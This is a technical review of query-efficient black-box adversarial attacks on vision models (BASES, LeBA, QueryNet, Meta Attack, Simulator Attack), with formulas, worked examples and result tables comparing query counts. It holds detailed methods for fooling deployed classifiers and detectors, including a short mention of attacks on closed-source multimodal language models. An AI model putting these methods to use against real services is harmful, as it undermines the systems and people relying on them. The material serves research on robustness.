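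The claim also rests on a narrow group of models. All the targets and surrogates in these experiments are convolutional networks, and each surrogate learned the same task as its target. Lord and colleagues leave open whether some kinds of network respond too differently for the attack to work. Cheng and colleagues' theoretical analysis indicates that a bad prior can affect how well their Bayesian optimisation attack performs, so they adjust the surrogate's weight automatically. GFCS has no such weight, but it discards any step that doesn't raise the target's loss.

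### Matching the surrogate to the search

A surrogate can also guide searches that don't step along gradients. *PriSM* (Ntais and Avgerinos, 2026) presents two such attacks, one based on local search and one on global search.

The local one, Saliency-Guided Square Attack (SGSA), changes how Square Attack places its squares. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to make a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image the surrogate is most sensitive to. The map sets the probability of placing a square at each position. Squares are small where saliency is high, for precise changes, and larger elsewhere. If the map doesn't help, the attack goes back to random placement.

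SGSA thus uses the surrogate to choose where to change the image and the target's outputs to decide which changes to keep. This should make it less sensitive than GFCS to a surrogate gradient with the wrong sign, since a region can be important to both models even if they respond to it in opposite ways.

The global one, Transfer-Guided Evolutionary Attack (TGEA), uses the surrogate only at the start. It runs CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a population of candidate images, samples new ones around the best, and adapts the spread of the samples to favor directions that have worked. Ntais and Avgerinos start it from images that already fool the surrogate rather than from random candidates. They make these images without any queries, using either white-box attacks such as PGD or a genetic algorithm that runs entirely on the surrogate.

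Ntais and Avgerinos report that, across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both attacks needed 30% to 60% fewer queries than baselines without a surrogate. SGSA used the fewest queries, while TGEA had the highest success rates. They conclude that the search method should match the kind of surrogate information. Knowing how the loss varies across the image helps a local search select its next small change. Images near the surrogate's decision boundary suit a global search, which needs varied starting points and can move away from those that don't transfer.

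## Can the attacker search over ensemble weights instead of pixels?

GFCS tries surrogates one at a time and queries the target after every step. The attacker can instead run a single white-box attack on all the surrogates combined and query the target only with the finished image. The attacker then uses the target's answers to decide how much weight to give each surrogate. Cai, Song and colleagues took this approach in 2022 with BASES (Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search). With 20 surrogates, the attacker searches over 20 weights instead of the 150,528 pixel values in an image for VGG-19.

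### One search inside another

In a targeted attack, let Lᵢ(x′, t) be surrogate i's loss for the desired class t, which falls as the surrogate becomes more confident in t. The attacker gives each of the N surrogates a weight wᵢ. The inner search looks for the image that minimises the weighted loss within the perturbation bound:

x*(w) = argmin Σᵢ wᵢ·Lᵢ(x′, t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

This is an ordinary PGD attack on the surrogates, so it takes no queries. The outer search looks for the weights whose image does best against the target:

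w* = argmin L_target(x*(w), t)

The attacker starts with equal weights and queries the target with the resulting image. If the attack fails, the attacker raises one weight, runs the inner search again and queries the new image, then does the same with that weight lowered. After these two queries, the attacker keeps the value that gave the lower loss on the target and moves on to the next weight.

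In a small example, the attacker has three surrogates and an image of three numbers. The total change can have an ℓ2 length of at most 1, a bound chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Surrogate 1's loss falls by 1 for every unit added to the first number and ignores the other two. Surrogates 2 and 3 respond in the same way to the second and third numbers. The change that most reduces the surrogates' weighted loss is therefore the weight vector w, scaled to length 1. The target's loss starts at 3 and changes by −3, +1 and −2 per unit added to the three numbers, so following surrogate 2 raises the target's loss. The attack succeeds when the target's loss is below zero.

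| Query | Weights | Change to the image | Target's loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | 0.69 | Starting point |
| 2 | (1.5, 1, 1) | (0.73, 0.49, 0.49) | 0.33 | Keep |
| 3 | (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.33, 0.67, 0.67) | 1.33 | Reject |
| 4 | (1.5, 1.5, 1) | (0.64, 0.64, 0.43) | 0.87 | Reject |
| 5 | (1.5, 0.5, 1) | (0.80, 0.27, 0.53) | −0.21 | Success |

The first update increases the weight of a surrogate that agrees with the target, and the second reduces the weight of one that doesn't. The attacker never measures the target's gradient with respect to the image's pixels.

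### How much of the success is transfer?

The main BASES experiments are targeted attacks with 20 surrogates, an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255 and up to 50 queries per image. The attack averaged 3.0 queries with a 95.9% success rate on VGG-19, 1.8 queries with 99.4% on DenseNet-121, and 1.8 queries with 99.7% on ResNeXt-50. Untargeted attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time with one or two queries on average. The BASES paper reports at least 30 times fewer queries than earlier attacks, which implies that those attacks needed at least 90 queries on VGG-19, but the comparison means little unless they also had 20 surrogates.

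On VGG-19, the first query uses equal weights, which makes it a plain transfer attack, and it succeeds on 54% of images before any search. The search raises the success rate to 96%. If the mean of 3.0 queries covers only successful attacks, as is usual, those that succeeded after the first query took about 5.6 queries on average. Counting the failures at 50 queries each would raise the mean to about 4.9.

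Testing all 20 weights takes 40 queries, so an attacker who succeeds at the fifth or sixth query has tested only two or three weights. By then, the attacker can hardly have learned which mixture of surrogates best imitates the target.

The BASES paper also compares the coordinate search with a search that uses the true gradient of the target's loss with respect to the weights, which a black-box attacker couldn't compute. The two searches did almost equally well, perhaps because the coordinate search is already efficient or because the exact weights don't matter much. A better way to estimate the best change of weights would therefore save few queries.

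### Feedback or repeated attempts?

Every change of weights also produces a new adversarial image, which might fool the target even if the attacker ignores its scores. If each attempt had an independent 54% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed on 95.5% of images. Real attempts on the same photograph are far from independent, because the adversarial images resemble each other and some photographs are harder to attack. Still, crediting the whole rise from 54% to 96% to feedback would require a comparison with an attacker who tries different weights but ignores the scores.

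*TransferBench* (Brau et al., 2025) tested ensemble attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and included baselines that don't use the target's answers to refine the attack. It found that refinement with queries brought "little to no benefit", contrary to earlier claims. Its poster describes the same two-level structure as BASES and attributes most of the success to the choice of surrogates.

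This is compatible with BASES's good results elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues list it, along with P-RGF, among the surrogate-assisted attacks that use both queries and perturbation size more efficiently. An attack can need very few queries because its images transfer well, whether or not the query feedback helps.

BASES can also attack a target that returns only a label. The attacker first runs the search against a different model that returns scores and stores every image the search generates. The attacker then submits the stored images to the hard-label target one by one until one gets the desired class, without using the target's answers to refine the images or choose the next one. The BASES paper reports that its perturbations transfer well enough for this to work, which is some evidence that a varied set of attempts is valuable even without refinement.

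### Object detectors

*Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) extended the weight search to object detectors, which output a list of boxes, each with a class, and to segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel.

Equal weights work badly for detectors because their losses are on different scales. In targeted attacks, YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's, so PGD mostly attacked YOLOv3. With equal weights and an ℓ∞ bound of 10/255, the attack fooled YOLOv3 on 91.5% of images but Faster R-CNN on only 27.9%, even though the attacker had full access to both models.

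Cai and colleagues correct this before the first query by setting

wᵢ = (L₁ + … + L_N) / (N·Lᵢ)

where the losses are those at the original image. Each product wᵢLᵢ then equals the average loss. With losses of 60 and 1, for example, the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, and each surrogate contributes 30.5 to the total. PGD follows gradients, so equal losses don't guarantee equal influence, but success on Faster R-CNN rose to 71.1% while success on YOLOv3 fell only to 85.7%.

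They tested the attack on five other detectors, using 500 photographs and five queries per image. They tried to make the detector report a chosen object that was absent from the original photograph. The table gives the success rate averaged over the five targets.

| Attack | ε = 10/255 | ε = 20/255 | ε = 30/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no search | 9.8% | 17.1% | 19.1% |
| Equal weights, with search | 24.2% | 38.7% | 48.0% |
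| Balanced weights, no search | 27.9% | 43.0% | 48.0% |
| Balanced weights, with search | 48.7% | 67.3% | 76.1% |
| Context-aware attack | 27.2% | 43.2% | 49.4% |

The search with equal weights is BASES. Balancing the weights, which doesn't use the target, helped at least as much as searching. DETR, the only target built around a transformer, was the hardest to fool in every row.

The context-aware attack, by the same research group, comes closest to testing the effect of repeated attempts. It also gets five queries, but uses them to try five attack plans prepared in advance. It did about as well as balanced weights without a search and clearly worse than balanced weights with a search. This suggests that feedback helps, but the comparison isn't clean because the context-aware attack fixes the weight on Faster R-CNN at only four times the weight on YOLOv3.

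The search also improved the attack on the surrogates. At 10/255 with balanced weights, it raised success from 71.1% to 86.0% on Faster R-CNN and from 85.7% to 96.9% on YOLOv3. There is no particular reason to expect this if the search only fits the weights to the target, so part of the gain seems to come from images that are more adversarial in general.

### Segmentation

In the targeted segmentation attacks, Cai and colleagues tried to relabel the whole region covered by the largest class in a street scene, such as the road. They measured the share of the region's pixels that received the desired class. With four surrogates and a bound of 8/255, 20 queries raised this share from 26.1% to 64.3% on the target model PSPNet and from 17.4% to 63.9% on DeepLabV3. Both targets used a deeper feature-extracting network than any surrogate. Most segmentation losses have similar values, so balancing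 them matters less and these gains come mainly from the extra queries. These results also don't show how much of the gain comes from the feedback rather than from repeated attempts.

The weight search can only choose among images that the ensemble can produce. Cai and colleagues showed this by attacking a detector and a segmentation model with the same image. When the ensemble contained only detectors, adjusting the weights improved the attack on the target detector but left the segmentation model almost unaffected. An ensemble of segmentation models had the opposite effect. With two surrogates of each type, the same image fooled both targets in 60% to 70% of attacks with a bound of 10/255, and in more than 80% with 20/255.

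### How many surrogates?

BASES compares ensembles of 4, 10 and 20 classifiers and finds that larger ensembles succeed more often. For detectors, Cai and colleagues measured the effect of adding surrogates one at a time, with five queries and a bound of 10/255. Averaged over the five targets, success was 28.7% with one surrogate, 48.7% with two, 57.4% with three, 66.3% with four and 67.7% with five.

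The fifth surrogate may add little partly because the query budget is fixed. Trying both directions for five weights takes ten queries, so an attacker with only five queries can't complete one pass. The order in which the surrogates were added to the ensemble could also matter.

Adding surrogates sometimes helps only when the attacker can use queries to vary their weights. In the segmentation attacks on a PSPNet with the same feature extractor as the surrogates, the attacker relabelled about 52% of pixels without queries, whether it used two surrogates or five. With 20 queries, going from two surrogates to five raised the share from 84.0% to 92.9%.

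*Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) studies transfer attacks that use ensembles of image classifiers and make no queries to the target. The loss on the target fell exponentially as the number of surrogates grew. The success rate of small ensembles depended heavily on which models they contained, so results from two or three surrogates may not hold for a different set of the same size.

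### What each query costs to compute

BASES saves queries by doing more computation between them. Each query requires N·T gradient computations, one for each of the N surrogates at each of the T PGD steps. With 20 surrogates, a query took about 18 seconds on the hardware used for BASES. The average successful attack on VGG-19 therefore took just under a minute, and a failed one took 15 minutes. Including the failures, 1,000 images would take about a day.

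Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a query costs. At Clarifai's 2018 price, using 87 fewer queries per image saves about 21 cents. The extra computation makes more sense when the target limits the number of queries or is likely to detect repeated ones.

Smaller ensembles are much faster. On a single RTX 3090 graphics card, Cai and colleagues needed 0.5 seconds per query with two surrogate detectors and 1 second with five. For segmentation of larger images, the times were 2.5 and 5.5 seconds, respectively.

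An attack can also save memory and time by leaving out some surrogates at each PGD step. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) varies which ones the attack uses from step to step. In one transfer experiment with four surrogates, using three at a time cut memory use from 18.4 to 13.3 GB and kept the average success rate over eight targets at 45.2%. With two at a time, the success rate was 44.4% and the running time fell from 5.4 to 3.1 minutes. The experiment had no query feedback, but the same method could speed up the inner search of BASES.

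### Setting the weights without the target

Several newer ensemble attacks adjust the weights but never query the target. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, describes two of them. AdaEA adapts the weights to reduce conflicts between the surrogates' gradients, and SMER chooses them by reinforcement learning.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) applies the idea to commercial language models that accept images. The attacker tries to make the altered image resemble a chosen target image in the internal features of several surrogates. The attacker scores the resemblance in each surrogate and recomputes the weights from the ratio of each score to its previous value. The weights therefore depend on progress on the surrogates, which may differ from progress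 on the target model.

*SEP-Attack* (2026), which attacks text classifiers, assumes that an attacker who can't query the target can't find the ideal weights. It draws many random weight vectors, then uses a determinantal point process, which favours varied subsets, to select a few that differ as much as possible. Each selected vector leads to a different adversarial text. An attacker with a small query budget could generate adversarial images the same way and submit them one at a time, which would also provide the missing comparison for BASES.

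## Does it pay to retrain the surrogate on the target's answers?

BASES adjusts each surrogate's weight but doesn't change the surrogates. An attacker could also retrain a surrogate on the target's answers so that its gradients more closely resemble the target's. The earliest version of this idea trained the surrogate from scratch on these answers.

### Buying a surrogate with queries

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) consider an attacker who gets only labels from the target and has no large set of labelled images. The attacker trains a surrogate, which they call a substitute, in four steps.

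1. Collect a small set of images, such as ten examples of each handwritten digit.
2. Query the target for the label of every new image in the set.
3. Train the surrogate from scratch on the labelled set.
4. For each image x with label y, add the image x + λ·sign(∇F_y(x)), where F_y is the surrogate's score for class y and λ is a step size. Then return to step 2.

The added images lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so their labels help position its decision boundary. When Papernot and colleagues queried random noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn.

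Each round doubles the set, so n starting images and ρ rounds take n·2^ρ queries. Papernot and colleagues tested the method on a digit classifier that MetaMind had trained for them and hosted online. They started with 100 digits drawn on a trackpad and ran six rounds, which took 6,400 queries. The surrogate classified only 67% of test digits correctly, but adversarial examples made on it fooled the target 78.7% of the time, with ε = 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm. The success rate rose to 84.2% when they started with 150 digits from the MNIST dataset.

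The attacker trains the surrogate once and can then use it on any number of images. Training takes 6,400 queries, or 0.64 per image when spread over the 10,000 digits in the test. An attacker with a single digit would use all 6,400 for one attempt, which fails about a fifth of the time. *Query Attack by Multi-Identity Surrogates* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports that Square Attack averaged 14 to 50 queries per digit under the same bound against three other networks. At that rate, the surrogate saves queries only after 130 to 460 digits, although Square Attack has the advantage of using the network's scores.

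Harder tasks take more queries. For 43 kinds of traffic sign, Papernot and colleagues started two of their three surrogates from 1,000 images. By the formula above, six rounds then take 64,000 queries, more than the 35,000 images used to train the target. To limit the growth, the attacker can double the set for only the first σ rounds and then make new images from κ randomly chosen ones per round, which takes n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries. With n = 100, σ = 3 and κ = 400, six rounds take 2,000 queries instead of 6,400.

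### Labels as a by-product

An attacker who already has trained surrogates can get labels without extra queries, because any query attack produces them. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) combines transfer with queries in three ways, one of which uses these labels. First, the attacker runs PGD on several surrogates and submits the result. If it fails, the attacker starts a query attack from that failed example instead of the original image. Second, the attacker adds the images from the query attack to a training set, with the target's labels, and periodically tunes the surrogates on it. Third, the attacker prioritizes the images that seem likely to need the fewest queries.

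The table shows the effect of the first two steps in targeted attacks on ordinarily trained models. The desired class was always the one to which the target assigned the lowest probability. Each cell gives the number of queries per adversarial example found, including queries from failed attacks. AutoZOOM is a successor to *ZOO* that estimates gradients from random directions.

| Dataset and query attack | Original image as start | Transferred start | Transferred start and tuning |
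|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AutoZOOM | 1,610 | 282 | 194 |
| MNIST, NES | 3,284 | 1,000 | 671 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM | 1,203 | 276 | 459 |
| CIFAR-10, NES | 1,091 | 340 | 427 |
| ImageNet, AutoZOOM | 44,354 | 30,089 | not tested |
| ImageNet, NES | 18,797 | 14,430 | not tested |

Starting from the transferred examples reduced queries by 69% to 82% on the two small datasets and by 23% to 32% on ImageNet. Many of the small images needed only one query, since about 63% of the examples transferred directly. Examples that failed to transfer still helped as starting points. For those images on CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM needed 781 queries when it started from the failed example and 2,143 when it started from the original image. On ImageNet only 3.4% transferred directly, so nearly all of the reduction came from better starting points.

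A good starting point also helps hard-label attacks. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that the Sign Flip Attack, which searches by flipping the signs of a few entries in the perturbation, averaged 10,522 queries on ResNet-50. Starting it from a pattern made on CLIP, without changing that surrogate, cut the average to 2,350, and half of the images took no more than 12 queries.

Tuning the surrogates had mixed results. On MNIST it saved about a third of the remaining queries and raised the share of direct transfers from 61% to at least 75%. On CIFAR-10 it made both attacks worse, and direct transfers fell from 66% to 20% with AutoZOOM and to 41% with NES. Suya and colleagues suspect that the images from a query attack are too similar to one another to make good training data. Their training set also started with only 1,000 ordinary images, so the surrogates may have forgotten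 some of what they had learned. They suggest mixing in more ordinary images or keeping some of the surrogates fixed, but tested neither. They didn't tune on ImageNet because it would have taken too much computation.

Suya and colleagues guess which images will take the fewest queries and attack those first. They query the target once with every transferred example, beginning with those that fooled the most surrogates in the fewest PGD steps. They then run the query attack on the examples that failed, in order of the target's loss on that first query. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the first ten successes out of 1,000 images took 20 queries, compared with 24,054 when they attacked one image at a time in random order.

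Most of that difference comes from trying all the transfers before any query attack. Even in random order, this reduces the number of queries to 101. The ordering matters more once the transfers run out. On ImageNet, it reduced the queries needed for ten successes out of 100 images from 285,855 to 78,844. An attacker who needs every image gains nothing from the ordering, since the total number of queries stays the same.

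### SimBA++

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) made retraining work on ImageNet in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*. They added it to SimBA++, a strong attack that leaves the surrogate fixed, so comparing the two versions shows how much retraining contributes.

SimBA++ keeps SimBA's trial-and-error search but picks a single pixel value to change with probability proportional to the size of the surrogate's gradient there. A Gaussian blur then spreads the change to neighbouring pixels. As in SGSA, the surrogate's gradient determines only where to change the image, so its sign doesn't matter.

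Every twenty iterations, the attacker also runs ten iterations of a white-box attack on the surrogate, starting from the current image and using momentum and a blurred gradient to improve transfer. The attacker checks the result of this direct transfer step with one query and keeps it if it helps. Transfer steps speed up the start of the search and can free it when it gets stuck. Yang and colleagues call the version without them SimBA+.

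### Matching slopes as well as scores

Learnable Black-Box Attack (LeBA) is SimBA++ with a surrogate that the attacker retrains during the attack. The retraining method, high-order gradient approximation, uses pairs of queries. Suppose the attacker changes an image from x to x′ and the target's probability for the true class goes from P to P′. For a small change, the target's gradient g_target satisfies

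g_target·(x′ − x) ≈ log P′ − log P

where g_target is the gradient of the log-probability. The attacker can therefore check the surrogate's gradient along this one direction. Let S be the surrogate's probability for the true class at x, and g the gradient of log S. The training loss is l_B + λ·l_F, with

l_B = mean of [g·(x′ − x) − γ·(log P′ − log P)]²

l_F = mean of (S − P)²

The backward loss l_B trains the surrogate to match the target's slope along each direction the attacker tried, and the forward loss l_F trains it to match the target's probability. The factor γ allows the surrogate's gradients to be generally longer or shorter than the target's. This difference is harmless because the attack only uses the gradients' directions and relative sizes. The attacker estimates γ from the ratio between the two models' typical slopes and updates it gradually. Since l_B already contains a gradient,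 training on it requires the derivative of a derivative, which gives the method its name.

Suppose a change lowers the target's probability from 0.50 to 0.45, so its logarithm falls by 0.105. With γ = 3, the surrogate's slope along that change should be −0.316. If it is −0.2, the squared error is 0.0135, and training makes the surrogate's slope steeper in that direction. If the surrogate's probability is 0.60 when the target's is 0.50, the forward error is 0.01. Yang and colleagues set λ to 0.01, so this adds only 0.0001 to the loss.

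The attacker retrains the surrogate after every 24 pairs and keeps the updated surrogate for the next image. Twenty-four slopes give almost no information about a gradient with 268,203 entries, so the method can work only if correcting the surrogate along a few directions also improves it along others, and on other images.

### What the retraining adds

Yang and colleagues ran untargeted ℓ2 attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, using the same bound and budget as the P-RGF experiments. The table gives the mean number of queries over successful attacks, averaged over three runs. The SimBA row is for a version with blurred changes.

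| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 875 | 874 | 423 | 1,150 | 1,516 |
| SimBA+ | 725 | 717 | 366 | 946 | 1,235 |
| SimBA++ | 296 | 187 | 166 | 420 | 555 |
| LeBA | 244 | 179 | 146 | 347 | 514 |

Adding transfer steps to SimBA+, which turns it into SimBA++, saved 55% to 74% of queries. Adding retraining to SimBA++, which turns it into LeBA, saved another 5% to 18%, with success rates equal or up to 0.8 percentage points higher. On ResNet-50 the query savings may be noise, because the worst of the three LeBA runs used more queries than the best SimBA++ run. On the other four targets, every LeBA run used fewer queries than every SimBA++ run.

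A cleaner test of what the surrogate learned is to stop training it and use it on new images. Yang and colleagues did this after attacking the first 1,000 images. They ran SimBA++ on 1,000 new images, once with the frozen retrained surrogate and once with the original, so only the surrogate's weights differed. With the retrained surrogate, the attack needed 17% fewer queries on Inception-v3, 12% fewer on ResNet-50 and Inception-v4, 11% fewer on Inception-ResNet-v2 and 2% fewer on VGG-16. For most of the targets, then, the surrogate had learned something that carried over to new images.

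Both parts of the loss reduced the number of queries. On Inception-v3, LeBA averaged 296 queries without retraining, 277 with the forward loss alone, 258 with the backward loss alone and 244 with both. Matching slopes thus helped more than matching probabilities, as one would expect in an attack that uses the surrogate for its gradients. Yang and colleagues also tried leaving the surrogate fixed and training a second network to correct its gradient, but this reduced queries by only 3%.

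Chen and colleagues found a larger benefit from retraining when they rounded every query to 8 bits per colour value, as most real services require. Rounding removes very small changes to an image. With rounding, ResNet-50 still classified 29.0% of images correctly after SimBA++ and 11.9% after LeBA, in ℓ∞ attacks with a bound of 16/255. Without rounding, the figures were 4.0% and 1.1%.

### Starting with untrained surrogates

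QueryNet, by Chen and colleagues, goes back to training surrogates only on the target's answers, but uses scores instead of labels. The attacker starts with three untrained networks and attacks thousands of images in parallel. Each round has three steps.

1. For every image that the target still classifies correctly, make several candidates. Each surrogate supplies one through the fast gradient sign method, and Square Attack and a variant of it supply others.
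2. Use the surrogates to predict which candidate will do best, and query the target with that one only. If L is the score of the true class minus the highest other score, the attacker picks the candidate xᵢ with the lowest value of

   Σⱼ wⱼ·L(Sⱼ(xᵢ), y)

   where Sⱼ is surrogate j and wⱼ is a weight that the attacker adjusts according to the target's answers.
3. Keep the candidate if it lowers the target's own L. Then retrain each surrogate to reproduce all the target's scores so far, by minimising the squared difference between the two models' outputs.

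Besides supplying gradients, the surrogates screen out bad candidates before the attacker sends them to the target. The attacker also uses an automatic search to change each network's architecture during retraining.

On CIFAR-10, with a wide residual network as the target and an ℓ2 bound of 3, QueryNet averaged 9.5 queries per image and Square Attack averaged 70. QueryNet's average depends on the number of images attacked. The attack covered about 9,600 images, so the surrogates could learn from roughly 90,000 answers. An attacker with one image would have only a few answers to train on.

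The reduction in queries is also smaller when the attack is harder. With an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255, QueryNet needed 70% fewer queries than Square Attack, but with 4/255 it needed only 20% fewer (1,103 against 1,372). These results also don't isolate the effect of retraining, because Chen and colleagues didn't run QueryNet on CIFAR-10 with surrogates trained once and then frozen. When they used ordinary trainable networks instead of the architecture search, the average at 16/255 rose from 16 to 34 queries, still below Square Attack's 53.

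On ImageNet, the surrogates were trained only once on the target's answers because repeated retraining would have taken too much computation. In ℓ∞ attacks on Inception-v3, these surrogates brought the average to 123 queries, barely below Square Attack's 132. With surrogates pretrained on ImageNet, the average fell to 75. For a task of this size, a pretrained surrogate saved far more queries than one built from a few answers per image.

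### Are the improvements slight?

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) write in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (BASES) that updating surrogates with query feedback brings "very slight improvements", but they give no figures alongside the claim. That is about right if the improvements are compared with the benefit of having a surrogate at all. On Inception-v3, the transfer steps in SimBA++ saved 430 queries per image and the retraining saved 52. Retraining can save few queries in an attack like BASES, which often succeeds within three.

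Retraining is more useful to an attacker with many images and one target. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries, LeBA used about 302,000 queries on the first 1,000 Inception-v3 images, and the retrained surrogate then saved 42 per new image. LeBA makes those queries for the attack anyway, so retraining adds only computation, and it starts saving queries during those first 1,000 images. If the attacker had made the queries only to train the surrogate, it would take about 7,300 more images to save as many. The saving lasts only as long as the target stays the same, since what the surrogate has learned about one model may not apply to its replacement.

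Retraining saved almost no queries with VGG-16, the weakest of LeBA's four surrogates, even though a poor surrogate has the most to learn. In attacks on Inception-v3, the mean stayed at about 337 queries and the success rate rose only from 98.7% to 99.1%. With the other three surrogates, all ResNets, retraining saved 15% to 20% of queries. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as insensitive to the choice of surrogate. A poor surrogate may need more correction than a few hundred answers per image can provide.

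An attacker can learn from fewer answers by retraining less of the model. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes CG-Attack, which does this with a model of adversarial changes instead of a surrogate classifier. It keeps some of the parameters learned beforehand and updates only the rest from the target's answers. An attacker can also do most of the learning in advance. Chen and colleagues note that the Simulator Attack, which trains a network to imitate unfamiliar targets, takes over 72 hours of GPU time before the first query.

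## Can an attacker model be trained before it meets the target?

An attacker who trains a model in advance, on classifiers they can query freely, has to adjust it only slightly during the attack. Meta-learning is one way to prepare the model for that adjustment. It trains a network on many related tasks to find parameters that can be adapted to a new task in a few training steps, using a few examples. Here each task is a different classifier, and the target is the new task.

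### Predicting the gradient

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2019) introduce Meta Attack in *Query-Efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and expands it again. It takes an image and is trained to output a map of the same size that matches a classifier's loss gradient at that image.

The attacker first computes the true gradients of n known classifiers on a set of training images. For classifier i, let X be a small batch of these images and Gᵢ their gradients. If A is the autoencoder and θ its parameters, one round of training is

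θᵢ′ = θ − α·∇‖A(X) − Gᵢ‖² for each classifier i

θ ← θ + η·(1/n)·Σᵢ(θᵢ′ − θ)

where α and η are step sizes. The first line adapts the autoencoder to one classifier. The second, an update rule called Reptile, moves the shared parameters towards the average of the adapted ones. The attacker may take several adaptation steps per classifier, but the paper's pseudocode takes one. In that case θᵢ′ − θ is simply −α times the gradient of classifier i's training loss, and the whole procedure is the same as ordinary training on all the classifiers together.

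At most steps of the attack, the autoencoder predicts the gradient. The attacker changes only the q colour values with the highest predictions and checks the new image with one query. At every m-th step, the attacker instead measures the slopes at q values chosen using the previous prediction, which takes two queries per slope. The attacker then uses these slopes to change the image and fine-tune the autoencoder.

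A cycle of m steps therefore takes 2q + m queries. On CIFAR-10, Du and colleagues set q to 500 and m to 5, so a cycle takes 1,005 queries. Measuring 500 values at every one of the five steps would take 5,005, and measuring all 3,072 would take 30,725.

They trained the autoencoder on 10,000 images and three classifiers per dataset. For CIFAR-10, where the target was a ResNet-18, the classifiers were two VGG networks and GoogLeNet. For Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 × 64 pixels, they used two VGG networks and a ResNet-18, so both targets had architectures related to those of classifiers used in training. Each cell gives the average number of queries and the success rate.

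| Target | AutoZOOM | Bandits | Meta Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, untargeted | 3,112, 100% | 4,491, 91% | 1,583, 94% |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-19, untargeted | 8,904, 100% | 9,159, 78% | 3,278, 99% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34, untargeted | 9,770, 100% | 9,978, 73% | 3,268, 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, targeted | 9,082, 100% | not tested | 3,667, 93% |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-19, targeted | 53,778, 87% | not tested | 11,498, 54% |
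| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34, targeted | 52,174, 95% | not tested | 12,897, 54% |

In untargeted attacks, Meta Attack needed 49% to 67% fewer queries than AutoZOOM. Du and colleagues call its success rates comparable to those of the other attacks, but in targeted attacks on Tiny ImageNet it failed on nearly half of the images.

Meta Attack did much worse in a later test. Ma, Chen and Yong (2020), in *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, ran it on four CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ2 bound of 4.6. It averaged 1,611 to 2,359 queries, while the bandit attack averaged 66 to 151. The bound is more than ten times the average change in Du's untargeted CIFAR-10 attacks, which was 0.34. A rough gradient is enough under such a loose bound, so an attack that starts by using many queries for measurements can't compete. Even with q reduced to 125, a single round of measurements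 took 250 queries. Meta Attack's advantage may hold only when the changes have to be very small.

### Imitating the target's answers

Ma and colleagues train a network, the Simulator, to predict the target's scores instead of its gradient. The Simulator replaces the target during most of a bandit attack.

The training data are recordings of attacks. To make each recording, the attacker runs the bandit attack against a randomly chosen known classifier and stores the first 100 pairs of queries with the classifier's scores. Each recording is one task, and training on it has two parts.

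1. **Adapt.** Starting from the shared parameters, the attacker trains the Simulator for 12 steps on the first 50 pairs. The loss is the squared difference between its scores and the classifier's. Training one network to reproduce another's outputs in this way is called knowledge distillation.
2. **Test.** The attacker computes the same loss on the last 50 pairs and uses its gradient to improve the shared parameters, averaging over 30 tasks at a time.

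The second loss comes from later queries, so the shared parameters improve only if adapting to the start of an attack helps predict the rest. The Simulator has to make the same kind of prediction in an attack on the target.

During the attack, the attacker queries the target in the first ten steps and in every fifth step after that, and queries the Simulator in the rest. The attacker keeps the ten latest pairs of outputs from the target and fine-tunes the Simulator on them each time a new pair arrives.

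Over 100 steps with two queries per step, the bandit attack makes 200 queries. The Simulator Attack queries the target only in the first ten steps and at every fifth step from 15 to 100. That takes 20 queries plus 36, for a total of 56, or 72% fewer. These totals exclude queries to check whether the image already fools the target, which the published algorithm doesn't include. With one check per step, the totals would be 300 and 156, and the reduction would be 48%.

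Ma and colleagues trained the Simulator, a ResNet-34, on 14 networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and on 16 for Tiny ImageNet. None of these networks was a target. Each cell in the table gives the average number of queries and the success rate for untargeted attacks with a budget of 10,000 queries and an ℓ2 bound of 4.6 or an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255.

| Target | Bandits | P-RGF | Simulator Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
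| CIFAR-10, WRN-28, ℓ2 | 107, 100% | 76, 100% | 48, 100% |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet-272, ℓ2 | 151, 100% | 64, 100% | 92, 100% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28, ℓ∞ | 611, 99.4% | 703, 97.7% | 466, 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet-272, ℓ∞ | 1,015, 99.6% | 742, 97.3% | 779, 96.5% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28, ℓ∞ | 262, 99.8% | 371, 98.0% | 196, 99.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNeXt-101, ℓ∞ | 1,737, 94.1% | 1,583, 83.9% | 1,380, 96.8% |

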